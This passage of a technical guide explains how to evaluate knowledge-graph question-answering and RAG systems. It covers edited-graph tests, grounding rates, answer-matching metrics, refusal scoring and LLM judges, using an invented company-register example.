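follow rate  =  ---------------------------------------------------
                number of edits where a(q, G) = r
```

The denominator leaves out questions the system answered incorrectly before the edit, since those answers may be wrong for reasons unrelated to reliance on the graph. In the example, the system followed two of the three edits, so its follow rate is 2/3, or about 0.67.

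It helps to divide the failures into unchanged answers and new wrong answers. An unchanged answer suggests that the model answered from memory or missed the edit. For example, it may have memorized that Keller left Birch GmbH. A new wrong answer suggests that the model used the edit but reasoned badly about it.

If a model reads its context only once, the evaluator can test it by editing that context. An agent can query the database again and find the original fact, so the evaluator has to edit a copy of the graph. In both cases, the evaluator should rerun the reference query on the edited graph, because other evidence may still support the old answer.

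### Experiments with edited graphs

*GRACE* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applied such edits to 4,028 questions from LC-QuAD 2.0, a public question set. It ran each question's query on Wikidata to find the answer and the facts leading to it, then made five versions of the evidence for each question. For a question asking which currency is used in the country whose capital is Paris, one edited version changes the answer from the euro to the French franc.

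The model chose from four options, which stayed the same for all five versions: the true answer, the replacement, "insufficient information" and another wrong answer. These are the results when the model always received the evidence:

| Version of the evidence | Expected choice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | true answer | 60.9% |
| Plausible wrong answers added | true answer | 59.3% |
| Highly connected nodes added | true answer | 59.9% |
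| Necessary relationship removed | insufficient information | 54.6% |
| Answer replaced | replacement | 42.4% |

Adding irrelevant facts barely changed accuracy, but replacing the answer lowered it by 18.5 points, probably because the replacement conflicted with what the model remembered. The 42.4% isn't a follow rate, because it includes questions that the model got wrong even with the intact evidence. There were many of these, possibly because the questions themselves were poor. Zhang and colleagues judged only 38% of their sample from LC-QuAD correct. Pham and colleagues recomputed the answers, but that doesn't fix badly worded questions.

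The 54.6% may be too high. In about 99% of the versions with a relationship removed, the text contained the phrase "Unknown entity", from which the model could have inferred that something was missing. An evaluator should check that removing a relationship leaves no such clue in the text.

The edits also showed a problem with skipping retrieval that ordinary accuracy tests would have missed. To reduce retrieval calls, Pham and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from the question alone whether the model could answer without the graph. One version skipped retrieval for 68% of the questions. Accuracy fell by only 1.4 points when the evidence was intact, but by 9.7 points, to 32.7%, when the evidence contained a replaced answer, because the model often never saw the new fact.

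Removals and changes need separate scores, because a method that improves one score can lower the other. Pham and colleagues built a component that shows the model which facts look relevant. It raised accuracy on replaced answers by 7.6 points but lowered accuracy on removed relationships from 55.4% to 47.4%. The remaining facts still looked relevant, so the model answered more often when it should have declined.

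Canedo made a cruder change by replacing each question's whole subgraph with one from another question. When the models could also use their own knowledge, their F1 fell from 0.627 to 0.231. F1 was 0.551 on questions a model could answer without a graph and 0.006 on the others, so almost all of the remaining score came from memory. Under the strict prompt, F1 fell from 0.579 to 0.005 because the models declined to answer. Reliance on the graph therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, so an evaluator should test with the prompt the system will use.

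### Recording how the system reached its answer

Some systems keep a log that shows whether an answer came from a graph query or from the model alone. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models*, use such records to calculate a Knowledge Grounded Rate. They assign each answer one of three states:

- **Structured** (weight 1): the answer comes entirely from running a query on the graph. For example, a query returns Alder AG.
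- **Synthesis** (weight 0.5): the graph supplies part of the result and the model completes it from its own knowledge. For example, a query returns Nordbau AG's three suppliers and the model decides which one Keller directs.
- **Parametric** (weight 0): the model answers without evidence from the graph.

The rate is the average weight over N questions, where aᵢ is the state of answer i and w its weight:

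```
KGR = (1/N) · Σ w(aᵢ)
```

Liu and colleagues compared their system, CCoR, with two earlier agents, ToG and PoG, which search the graph from entity to entity. CCoR searches for a chain of relationship types and runs it as a query. If the question has a further condition, such as a nationality, it builds another chain to check that condition in the graph too. All of these results are percentages and use GPT-4.1-mini:

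| Method | WebQSP, F1 | WebQSP, KGR | CWQ, F1 | CWQ, KGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without a graph | 47.7 | 0 | 32.1 | 0 |
| ToG | 57.5 | 56.5 | 41.2 | 30.3 |
| PoG | 64.0 | 63.3 | 42.2 | 37.1 |
| CCoR | 78.0 | 90.4 | 57.8 | 69.1 |

One question asks which of Nate Robinson's teams has the fight song "Bow Down to Washington". ToG and PoG each made at least 30 model calls without finding the team, then answered "University of Washington" from memory. CCoR retrieved eight teams, checked their fight songs in the graph, and returned the correct one, Washington Huskies football.

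The Knowledge Grounded Rate is cheap because it needs no repeated runs, but it records the route to an answer, not whether the evidence determined it. Suppose the model remembers that Keller directs Alder AG and writes this query:

```
MATCH (c:Company {name: 'Alder AG'})
RETURN c.name
```

The database returns "Alder AG", so the answer would count as structured, but it would stay the same if Keller's directorship were missing from the graph. The states also don't fit systems in which the model reads serialised facts and writes the answer itself. There, a log records which facts the model received, but not whether it used them.

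Liu and colleagues also multiply the Knowledge Grounded Rate by F1 to get a score called Faithful-F1. The score can be misleading because it multiplies two averages. Suppose a system answers one question incorrectly from the graph and another correctly from memory. F1 and the rate are both 0.5, so Faithful-F1 is 0.25, although no answer was both correct and based on the graph. Multiplying the two values for each question before averaging would give 0.

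### Asking a model where the answer came from

Another inexpensive method is to use a language model to judge whether an answer came from the retrieved facts. Yao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Efficient and Generalizable Graph Retriever for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering*, used GPT-4o-mini to do this for questions where their system had found a correct answer. On both WebQSP and CWQ, it classified at least 90% of these answers as coming from the retrieved facts. They call this share the "hallucination score", although a higher value means more reliance on the retrieved facts.

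Asking a model to judge whether an answer came from the graph gives weaker evidence than editing the graph, because the judge can't observe what caused the answer. If the context contains "Alder AG" and the answer is "Alder AG", the judge's input is the same whether the answering model took the name from the context or from its training. The judge can check whether the context supports the answer, but a claim-by-claim faithfulness check already measures that. This ambiguity is common on WebQSP, where GPT-4.1-mini had an F1 of 47.7% without any graph.

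A judge has more information if the system writes out its reasoning. *Beyond Correctness* (Xu et al., 2025) used a model to judge whether search agents' reasoning made proper use of the text they had just retrieved. On HotpotQA, 56.4% of one agent's reasoning steps passed, as did 58.6% of another's. Such a check can find reasoning that ignores or contradicts the evidence. A pass is less informative, since a model can mention the evidence in its reasoning and still take the answer from memory.

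### When a system should not follow an edit

A model that rejects an edited fact as implausible is not always at fault. If the edited graph states that Keller has directed Cedar SA since 1819, a good system should question the date. In the example about Paris, a model that still answers "the euro" loses a point even though that is true in the real world. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that their replaced answers measure consistency with the evidence, not truth.

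Following every edit shows that a system uses its evidence, but it also means that errors in the graph will reach its users. Canedo found that models given the wrong subgraph did not signal that anything was wrong, and cites an earlier experiment in which inserting false facts into a graph lowered one system's F1 from 70% to 38%.

Evaluators can avoid some refusals by making plausible edits. For example, an edit should move Keller's directorship to another company, not to Basel, and give it possible dates. Invented names can prevent more refusals, because the model learned nothing about them in training that could conflict with the edit. But a test with invented names shows only whether the model uses the evidence. To test whether the model follows the evidence over what it learned in training, evaluators have to use real names and facts that it learned.

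Some answers will report the conflict, for example "The register names Cedar SA, but I recall that Keller directs Alder AG." These are best counted separately from answers that silently keep the old fact. A tool for searching the register should still report what the register contains, but a bank about to lend to Cedar SA may find an answer with the warning more useful than one without it.

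## Scoring the answer for correctness, completeness and relevance

A system can use the graph and still get the answer wrong. Suppose it reads the six relationships, overlooks the end date of Keller's directorship at Birch GmbH, and answers "Alder AG and Birch GmbH". The reference answer, which comes from running the query on the graph, is "Alder AG". Depending on the measure, the system's answer gets no credit, partial credit or full marks. All of these scores would be misleading if the reference answer were wrong.

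### Comparing lists of names

Exact match gives an answer 1 if it is the same as the reference, usually ignoring capitals and punctuation, and 0 otherwise. "Alder AG and Birch GmbH" gets 0 even though some of it is right, and so does "Cedar SA", which is entirely wrong.

Hits@1 is more generous. It is the share of questions for which the first name in the answer is correct, as *Memory-augmented Query Reconstruction for LLM-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2025) defines it:

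```
Hits@1 = questions whose first answer is in the reference / all questions
```

The example gets 1 because Alder AG comes first. "Birch GmbH and Alder AG" would get 0, although it means the same thing. The measure makes sense for systems that rank their answers, but the order of a list written by a language model may not be a ranking.

Some researchers count an answer as a hit if any name in it is correct. *LLM-based Discriminative Reasoning for Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (2024) calls this a miscalculation. If the reference is "apple" and the model answers "pear, apple, banana", the score should be 0, but this rule gives 1. *Ontology-Guided Reverse Thinking Makes Large Language Models Stronger* (2025) uses the rule, and its example is a question about India's religion where the reference is "Hinduism" and the answer "Christianity, Hinduism, Islam" gets full marks. A system scored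 this way could answer every question about companies with a list of all the companies in the graph and get a perfect score. Published Hits@1 figures are therefore comparable only if they follow the same rule.

Set precision and recall take the whole list into account. If A is the set of names in the answer and R the set in the reference, then:

```
precision = |A ∩ R| / |A|
recall    = |A ∩ R| / |R|
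F1        = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)
```

The answer "Alder AG and Birch GmbH" has a precision of 1/2, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. Recall measures completeness. If the question were "Which companies supply Nordbau AG?" and the system answered only "Alder AG", precision would be 1 but recall would be 1/3, giving an F1 of 0.5. Hits@1 would still be 1, even though two suppliers are missing. *Reasoning of Large Language Models over Knowledge Graphs with Super-Relations* (2025) accordingly recommends Hits@1 for questions with a single answer and adds F1 for those with several.

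"Accuracy" can also mean different things. *Ontology-Guided Reverse Thinking Makes Large Language Models Stronger* calculates it the same way as recall. In Zhang and colleagues' results for their KGQAGen questions, accuracy and recall are identical for all 14 systems when names have to match exactly, so accuracy seems to be recall there too. By that measure, the answer "Alder AG and Birch GmbH" would be 100% accurate.

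The method of averaging F1 affects the score when some questions have long answers. Suppose a system correctly answers a question that has one reference name, then gives nine wrong names for a question that has nine. Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each question, is (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5. Pooling the names from both questions gives one correct, nine wrong and nine missing, for an F1 of 0.1. Macro-F1 is usually the better choice because users ask questions one at a time, and a single long list should not dominate the score.

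If the reference answer is "none", R is empty and recall is 0/0. The question about Keller will have this reference answer once someone records her departure from Alder AG. A sensible rule is to give a score of 1 if the system answers "none" and 0 if it names a company.

### Different names for the same answer

All of these measures require a program to decide whether two names match. In WebQSP, the reference answer to "What is the Australian dollar called?" is "AUD", so exact matching rejects "Australian dollar". Zhang and colleagues give "Germany" and "Federal Republic of Germany" as another pair that exact matching treats as different.

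Their remedy is to compare the names exactly and, if that fails, ask GPT-4o-mini whether the answer means the same as the reference. These are some of the accuracy scores on the KGQAGen questions, in percent:

| System | Exact match | Semantic match |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, no graph | 6.9 | 12.3 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, no graph | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4o, no graph | 45.3 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4.1, no graph | 47.4 | 57.0 |
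| PoG, an agent that searches the graph with GPT-4o | 50.7 | 60.2 |
| GPT-4o, given exactly the facts it needs | 82.5 | 84.9 |

Semantic matching raised most of the scores by several points. Even on FreebaseQA, where GPT-4o already scored 90.4% without a graph, it raised accuracy to 95.7%. It also reversed the ranking of the two small models.

GPT-4o gained much less from semantic matching when it received the necessary facts, probably because it could copy the names as the graph spells them. A model that answers from memory is more likely to use another name. Exact matching therefore exaggerates how much the facts help. The facts raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 37.2 points under exact matching but 30.7 under semantic matching. PoG gained about as much from semantic matching as the models without a graph did, perhaps because it often falls back on memory.

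*BYOKG-RAG* (2025) reports similar scores from Hit@1 and from a language model judge. Its system retrieves nodes by following paths or running queries. On a version of WebQSP, its Hit@1 was 86.6%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 86.8% of its answers correct. On a version of CWQ, the figures were 73.6% and 74.2%. The two methods may still have disagreed on individual questions, but the similar averages are consistent with the idea that spelling is a smaller problem when names come directly from the graph.

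Zhang and colleagues consult the model only after an exact match fails, so its judgments can raise a score but never lower it. If the model is too lenient, every system looks better than it is. This is a risk with company names, because "Alder AG" and "Alder Holding AG" may be separate companies with different directors.

With a property graph, an evaluator can avoid many of these decisions. If the graph stores each company's alternative names, a program can find the node each name in the answer refers to and compare nodes instead of text. A judge then has to decide only the cases the program can't resolve.

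### Answers written in sentences

Many systems answer in full sentences, which rarely match a reference word for word. ROUGE-L, an older measure, finds the longest sequence of words that appear in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them. In its F1 form, precision is the length of this sequence divided by the length of the answer, and recall is its length divided by the length of the reference.

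ROUGE-L penalises correct answers for being long. If the reference answer is "Alder AG", the wrong answer "Alder AG and Birch GmbH" scores 0.57 because two of its five words match. "Alder AG is the only one of Nordbau AG's suppliers that Mara Keller directs today" is correct but scores 0.24 because it has 15 words. Differences in wording and length may explain some odd results in *When to use Graphs in RAG*. On medical questions that required complex reasoning, the graph system HippoRAG2 and a plain RAG system had similar answer accuracy (62.0% and 58.6%), but HippoRAG2's ROUGE-L was more than twice as high (37.0% against 15.6%).

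Claim-level F1 compares what the texts state instead of their words. A language model splits the answer and the reference into claims and sorts them into true positives (TP), which are in both, false positives (FP), which are only in the answer, and false negatives (FN), which are only in the reference. Ragas' *Answer Correctness* gives the formula:

```
claim F1 = TP / (TP + 0.5 · (FP + FN))
```

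In its example, an answer correctly gives Einstein's birth year as 1879 but gives his birthplace as Spain instead of Germany. The year is a true positive. A wrong detail that replaces a right one counts twice, here as a false positive for Spain and a false negative for Germany, so the score is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5.

If each relationship counts as one claim, the reference "Alder AG" contains two claims, that Keller directs Alder AG today and that Alder AG supplies Nordbau AG. The answer "Alder AG and Birch GmbH" contains both of these and two about Birch GmbH, which gives two true positives, two false positives and a claim F1 of 2/(2 + 1) = 0.67. One false positive is the claim that Birch GmbH supplies Nordbau AG. It is true according to the graph, and the evaluator counted it as supported when measuring faithfulness, but it is not in the reference.

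The appendix of *When to use Graphs in RAG* gives the formula as 2·TP/(TP + FP + FN). This must be a misprint, because a perfect answer would score 2 and the wrong answer in the example would score 1. The correct form is 2·TP/(2·TP + FP + FN), which is equivalent to the Ragas formula.

### Why a wrong answer can score 0.725

Embedding similarity is another way to compare an answer with a reference. A model turns each text into a vector, and a program calculates the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. The accuracy score in *When to use Graphs in RAG* combines this similarity with claim F1:

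```
answer accuracy = 0.75 · claim F1 + 0.25 · similarity
```

If the similarity between "Alder AG and Birch GmbH" and "Alder AG" is 0.9, the score is 0.75 · 0.67 + 0.25 · 0.9 ≈ 0.725. That is high for an answer that could lead a bank to believe Keller still runs Birch GmbH.

Most of the score (0.5) comes from claim F1, which gives credit for the correct half of the answer. Partial credit is reasonable for a list of 20 suppliers with one mistake, but can be misleading when a single wrong name makes an answer unusable. The other 0.225 comes from similarity, which reflects shared words and topics more than truth. The answer "Birch GmbH" alone has a claim F1 of 0, but would still score 0.2 if its similarity to the reference were 0.8.

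A correct answer can score lower than this wrong one. An example is "Alder AG, which has its seat in Basel. Birch GmbH and Cedar SA also supply Nordbau AG." It names the right company and adds three true claims, but these count as false positives because the reference doesn't contain them. Its claim F1 is 2/(2 + 1.5) = 0.57, and with the same similarity of 0.9 its combined score is 0.65.

In *Structure Over Scale*, Saouda, Bale and colleagues (2026) used the same weights to compare graph-based systems on the medical questions from this benchmark. The best system averaged 0.690, lower than the score for the wrong answer about Keller. An average of 0.69 could mean that a system answered about two-thirds of the questions perfectly, or that nearly every answer was partly wrong. Also reporting the share of fully correct answers would distinguish these cases.

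*Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain* (2024) found that the Ragas version of the combined score agreed fairly well with an expert's evaluation. Ragas also lets evaluators change the weights. For short answers from a graph, setting the similarity weight to 0 loses little, since claim F1 already covers the facts.

The evaluator can ask a judge whether the answer is equivalent to the reference instead of calculating a score. Zhong and Chen (2026), in *Text-Graph Synergy*, chose this method because exact matching often penalises correct but wordy answers. They prompt the judge to accept other names for the same thing and to ignore extra information unless it introduces a contradiction. An answer with incorrect facts counts as incorrect.

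A judge that follows these rules should reject "Alder AG and Birch GmbH" and accept the longer answer that mentions Basel. But the reference "Alder AG" doesn't rule out Keller directing another supplier, so a judge could treat Birch GmbH as harmless extra information. The reference "Alder AG and no other company" is safer.

The table compares the measures, assuming that a program first extracts the companies that each answer gives as directed by Keller:

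| Measure | "Alder AG and Birch GmbH" (wrong) | Alder AG with three true details (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match on the full text | 0 | 0 |
| Hits@1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set F1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Claim F1 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Combined score, similarity 0.9 | 0.725 | 0.65 |
| Judge with a closed reference | incorrect | correct |

### Choosing a measure for each kind of answer

The best measure depends on the form of the answer:

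| Expected answer | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| One entity | Whether the answer names the same node as the reference, with a judge for unclear names |
| A list | Set precision and recall, and the share of lists that are exactly right |
| A number or date | A numerical comparison, with a stated unit and tolerance |
| Prose | Claim precision and recall, or a judge's comparison with the reference |

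Numbers need a separate scoring rule because text measures handle them badly. If the question is how many companies supply Nordbau AG, "3", "three" and "three companies" are all correct, so a program should convert them to the same value before comparing them with the reference answer. "Four companies" is wrong, although its embedding is probably close to that of "three companies". A small tolerance makes sense for a rounded sum of money but not for a count of suppliers.

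For summaries, *When to use Graphs in RAG* adds evidence coverage, the share of the reference evidence that appears in the answer. It measures only completeness, so a longer answer can raise it without being more accurate. In the medical comparison by Saouda and colleagues, the global version of Microsoft's GraphRAG had the highest coverage (0.649) but the lowest correctness (0.573). They attribute this to a loss of specific facts in the community summaries. Long answers may also have contributed, because true statements missing from the reference lower claim F1.

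Any measure is worth testing on the evaluator's own data. In *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, Brabant (2026) compared answer scores from four software libraries with human evaluations, using questions that annotators had written from business data. Brabant recommends a similar test for any RAG system under development, to see whether the available measures approximate the quality its developers care about.

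### Scoring refusals separately

A response such as "The records do not show this" is neither a correct answer to an answerable question nor a false statement. If the evaluator counts it as an error, a cautious system and a careless one can get the same score. Here are invented results for two systems on 80 questions that the graph can answer and 20 that it can't:

| Result | System A | System B |
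|---|---|---|
| Answerable, correct answer | 56 | 56 |
| Answerable, wrong answer | 24 | 4 |
| Answerable, declined | 0 | 20 |
| Unanswerable, declined | 0 | 18 |
| Unanswerable, answered anyway | 20 | 2 |

Both systems correctly answer 70% of the answerable questions, but system A gives 44 wrong answers and system B gives only 6. When system B attempts an answerable question, it is right 93% of the time (56 of 60).

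Zhong and Chen instruct the model to decline when the evidence is insufficient, but they instruct the judge to mark any response that expresses uncertainty or fails to give the required answer as incorrect. Their scores therefore don't distinguish declining from answering wrongly, and a model can lose points for following its instructions.

Scoring only the unanswerable questions is misleading too. Han and colleagues tested several systems on MultiHop-RAG, a question set about news articles. Some of its questions have no answer in the articles, so the correct response is that the information is insufficient. The other questions ask the system to infer an entity, compare facts or put events in order. These are the shares of correct responses, in percent, with Llama-3.1-8B as the answering model:

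| What the system retrieves | No answer | Inference | Comparison | Time | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text passages, without a graph | 96.0 | 92.2 | 57.6 | 30.7 | 67.0 |
| Relationships only | 98.7 | 55.8 | 22.6 | 18.7 | 41.2 |
| Community summaries | 19.3 | 89.3 | 64.0 | 53.3 | 64.4 |

The system that retrieved only relationships did best on the questions without an answer and worst on all the others. It probably declined to answer so often because it rarely had enough evidence, not because it could tell which questions were unanswerable. A system that always declines would get 100% in the first column and 0% in the next three.

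Community summaries had the opposite effect. They led to more correct answers than text passages on comparisons and questions about time, but the model answered about four-fifths of the unanswerable questions instead of declining. The two systems' overall scores were similar, at 64.4% and 67.0%, so a developer who read only those scores would miss both the advantage and the danger of using summaries.

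The prompt also affects how often a system declines to answer. *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (2026) compared several versions of a graph-based system using GPT-4o-mini. All the versions declined fewer than half of the unanswerable questions, and only the one told to rely solely on the retrieved information did better than the baseline without a graph. Newer models may decline more reliably.

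To count refusals, an evaluator has to recognise them. *DeclineCraft* (2026) uses a language model to sort responses into three groups. For the question "Where does Dorn KG have its seat?", about a company that is not in the graph, they could be:

- **Abstain:** "The register does not contain this information."
- **Deny:** "There is no company called Dorn KG."
- **Answer:** "Dorn KG has its seat in Basel."

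*DeclineCraft* does not count denying that something exists as a correct abstention. This rule is right for the example because a company can exist without being in the graph. Two other models relabeled 1,008 of the responses and agreed with the original labels in 92.8% and 86.8% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.89 and 0.80. Most disagreements involved responses that both declined to answer and denied that the thing existed. Agreement among models doesn't show that people would assign the same labels, but this task seems easier than judging whether an answer is correct.

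A response such as "She directs none of them" is an answer, not a refusal.

### Whether the answer addresses the question

Ragas calculates answer relevance by working backwards from the answer. A language model receives the answer and generates a question that it could be answering. Ragas' *Response Relevancy* repeats this three times by default. The score is the average embedding similarity between the original question q and the n generated questions qᵢ:

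```
answer relevance = (1/n) · Σ sim(q, qᵢ)
```

The method assumes that someone could reconstruct the question from a good answer, and it doesn't check whether the answer is true. In the documentation's example, the question is where France is and what its capital is. If the answer is only that France is in western Europe, the generated questions will be about its location and not its capital, so the score will be lower.

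The assumption fails when the answer is just "Alder AG". The model that generates the questions is given neither the original question nor the graph, so it might generate "What is the name of the company?" or "Which Swiss company begins with A?". Neither resembles the question about Keller, so the score will be low even though the answer is what the user wanted. "Mara Keller directs Alder AG, a supplier of Nordbau AG" contains the same answer, but the question generated from it will be close to the original. Answers that repeat the question therefore score higher. The problem is worse for numbers, since "3" could answer many unrelated questions.

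Adding the missing words before scoring would not solve the problem. If a program uses the question to expand "Alder AG" into a full sentence, the questions generated from that sentence will resemble the original question because the program put the original's words into the answer.

The telecom study found that some generated questions were incorrect or trivial paraphrases. Its main objection was to treating cosine similarity as an absolute score, because the result then depends on the choice of model. Good answers also score below 1. In the Ragas documentation, a correct and complete answer about the date of the first Super Bowl gets 0.917. *ragR* (2026), which implements the Ragas measures in the programming language R, reports two experiments in which people rated every answer fully relevant. In one comparison, the human average was 1 and the automatic average was 0.95. The score is therefore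 better for comparing answers of similar length and style than for setting a pass mark.

Refusals need separate treatment here too. In AutoRAG-Research's *Response Relevancy*, which follows the Ragas method, a model generates questions from the answer, and the score is 0 if it labels the answer noncommittal every time. A correct refusal to give Dorn KG's seat would lower the average, so the evaluator should calculate answer relevance only for responses that attempt an answer.

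The simplest alternative is to show a judge both the question and the answer and ask for a rating from 0 to 10. The judge can then see that "Alder AG" names a supplier, as the question requires. Es and colleagues tried this in 2023 with GPT-3.5 on pairs of answers, one of them deliberately incomplete. The ratings agreed with the human preference in only 52% of cases, compared with 78% for the method that uses generated questions. Ties, which they broke at random, may account for part of the poor result.

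That experiment is weak evidence against rating short graph answers directly today, because the model is old and the answers were not bare names taken from a graph. A current model would probably do better, but an evaluator should confirm this on some hand-rated examples. The evaluator should also use the prompt to tell the judge to ignore whether the answer is true, since otherwise the rating may mix relevance with correctness.

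A program can catch some irrelevant answers without a judge. The question about Keller asks for companies, so "Basel" is irrelevant because its node lacks the label Company. This check takes little compute, but it wouldn't detect an incomplete list.

### Broad questions without a reference answer

None of the correctness measures works without a reference, and many broad questions have no single right answer. One question in the evaluation of Microsoft's GraphRAG asked how guests on a technology podcast perceive the impact of privacy laws. Edge and colleagues gave a language model the question and two systems' answers, and had it choose the better one, or declare a tie, by each of four criteria:

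- **Comprehensiveness:** how fully the answer covers all aspects of the question.
- **Diversity:** how varied its perspectives and insights are.
- **Empowerment:** how well it helps the reader understand the topic and make informed judgements.
- **Directness:** how specifically and clearly it addresses the question.

Edge and colleagues used directness as a control. A short, direct answer usually covers less and offers fewer perspectives, so they did not expect any system to win on all four criteria. If one had, this would have suggested that the judge preferred that system's answers regardless of the criterion.

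The evaluation used 125 questions for each of two collections, one of podcast transcripts and one of news articles, and repeated each comparison five times. The systems that drew on the whole collection beat plain RAG on comprehensiveness in 72–83% of comparisons and on diversity in 62–82%. Plain RAG gave the most direct answers throughout, as expected, and the results for empowerment were mixed. The order and length of the answers can influence the judgments in such comparisons.

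To check the judge's verdicts, Edge and colleagues used another model to extract the factual claims from each answer. They measured comprehensiveness by the number of claims and diversity by the number of groups of similar claims. Answers based on the whole collection contained about 31 to 34 claims on average, compared with 25 to 27 for plain RAG. The judge's choice agreed with the claim count in 78% of comparisons for comprehensiveness, and with the number of groups in 69–70% for diversity. But these figures exclude ties, which made up more than 60% of the comparisons.

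The four criteria and the claim counts don't measure truth. The judge is given the question and the answers but not the documents, so it can't tell whether a plausible detail is invented. The extracted claims are verifiable in principle, but Edge and colleagues only counted them. They acknowledge that comparing how often the systems fabricate information would strengthen the analysis.

Suppose a user asks how Nordbau AG's suppliers are connected, and one system answers that Mara Keller directs Alder AG and used to direct Birch GmbH. Another system gives the same answer but adds two invented claims, that Keller's brother founded Cedar SA and that Dorn KG finances all three suppliers. The longer answer contains more claims and covers more connections, so it would probably win on comprehensiveness and diversity. It might also win on empowerment, since it seems to explain more. The shorter answer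 might win on directness, but only because it is concise.

Later studies have adopted these criteria. *FG-RAG* (2025) reports win rates for comprehensiveness, diversity and empowerment, but replaces directness with an overall verdict. Its system won 59–73% of the overall comparisons with LightRAG. Omitting directness removes the control that could reveal whether a judge generally prefers one system. The overall verdict also does not measure whether the answers are true.

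An evaluator who uses pairwise comparisons should also check a random sample of claims from each system against the source documents, not just the community summaries. If a system wins on comprehensiveness but more of its claims are unsupported, its additional detail may be a reason to reject it.

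## Using a strong model as judge and checking it against people

Faithfulness scores, and most correctness scores for written answers, depend on a language model's verdicts. Some of those verdicts are wrong, and the model may make more mistakes on one system's answers than on another's. An evaluator can have people label a sample of the same answers, use the labels to estimate these errors, and correct the scores.

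### Three jobs for a strong model

A strong model can write the reference answers, compare answers with supplied references, or score answers without a reference. Each job can introduce a different error.

Suppose a model writes the reference answer to the question about Mara Keller from the six relationships, but overlooks the end date and produces "Alder AG and Birch GmbH". A judge that compares answers with this reference will mark the correct answer, "Alder AG", as incomplete and accept the wrong one. The judge is comparing the answers correctly, so checking how well it does this won't reveal the error in the reference.

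A judge that only compares an answer with a reference can check whether the two match without needing facts about who directs which company. It may still treat Alder AG and Alder Holding AG as one company, or reject a correct answer because of an added detail.

To check faithfulness without a reference answer, the judge must interpret the dates and relation directions in the context itself, and it can miss the same end date that the answering model missed. To check correctness with neither a reference nor evidence, it can rely only on what it learned in training, which is of little use for a private graph.

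In the Swiss registry study, GPT-5 wrote the reference answers to the graph-based questions and also scored the systems' answers, which Capozzi and Helbing acknowledge. If GPT-5 misread a subgraph, its error became part of the reference answer, and a system that made the same error would score better for it. The 60 handwritten questions avoid this problem.

In other evaluations, people write the reference answers and a model compares responses with them. In a contest described in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models track* (2026), assessors from NIST, the US standards institute, were going to grade the models' answers but instead wrote reference answers for 37 of the 50 questions. GPT-5 then compared all the models' responses with these references. Zhang, Smucker and Clarke (2026), in *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems*, divided the work in the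 same way to evaluate reports that help readers judge news articles. Three assessors researched each of 30 articles, and one of them merged the results into a list of questions with short answers. A model then checked which of these answers each report contained. Its ranking of the systems was close to the assessors' own, with a Kendall's τ of 0.872, where 1 means the same order.

With a property graph, a checked query can produce many of the references, so the model only has to compare.

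### What to ask the judge

The judge can give one verdict per claim or one score for the whole answer. Es and colleagues tried both on WikiEval, their 2023 set of Wikipedia questions. For faithfulness, the claim-by-claim method agreed with people's preferences in 95% of answer pairs. The same model's scores from 0 to 10 agreed in 72%, and its direct picks of the more faithful answer agreed in 54%, little better than guessing. Models newer than GPT-3.5 may well narrow the gap, but claim verdicts are still easier to check, because a reader who sees "Keller directs Birch GmbH today: supported" can look up the end date, but can't tell from a score of 7 out of 10 what the judge got wrong.

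Scores on a continuous scale can be hard to interpret. In the registry study, GPT-5 gave one answer 0.55 for completeness, although the answer named the right person, both companies and the roles. It omitted the internal database identifiers that the reference also contained.

Even on a three-level scale, judges disagree about when to use the middle level. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) had people and GPT-4o decide whether a cited passage gave full, partial or no support to a sentence. People who hadn't seen the model's labels chose "partial" for 25% of the sentences, while GPT-4o chose it for 36%. If an evaluator needs a scale, it helps to define each level by something countable. In Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues' *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026), a passage gets 2 points if it covers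 one part of the question, 3 if it covers two or three, and 4 if it covers more.

The judge also needs to see all the evidence for a claim. Thakur and colleagues gave GPT-4o one passage at a time, which seemed to work better than giving it several at once. To save money, they checked only the first passage cited for each sentence. Neither choice suits a graph, where a claim can depend on several relationships. "Keller directs one of Nordbau AG's suppliers" depends on two, so a judge that receives only one of them should reject the claim even though the full context supports it.

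For the answer "Alder AG and Birch GmbH", an instruction for one of the claims could be:

```
Evidence: [the full text that the answering model read]
Claim: Mara Keller directs Birch GmbH today.

Decide whether the evidence supports the claim.
Use only the evidence, even if you know more about the subject.
A directorship without an end date is current.
Copy the line or lines that decide the matter, or write "none".
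Then give one verdict: supported, contradicted or not mentioned.
```

The judge should copy the line about Birch GmbH with its end date and answer "contradicted". A program can check that the copied line occurs in the evidence. The instruction includes the convention for missing end dates because judges might otherwise apply different ones. Separating "contradicted" from "not mentioned" lets the evaluator calculate faithfulness by either Ragas' rule or DeepEval's looser one.

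A judge that compares a whole answer with a reference needs a rule for answers that are partly right. Zhang, Smucker and Clarke let a contradiction override any support. Under that rule, "Alder AG and Birch GmbH" fails against the reference "Alder AG and no other company", because including Birch GmbH contradicts the reference even though Alder AG is correct.

### Repeats and model versions

A judge model can give different verdicts on the same answer. Akarsu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge the faithfulness of 300 answers twice on the same day, and 12% of the verdicts changed. When they repeated the test with identical inputs eleven weeks later, 44% differed from the original verdicts. For GPT-4.1, about half differed, so agreement was no better than chance, and the share of answers it accepted had risen by 41 percentage points.

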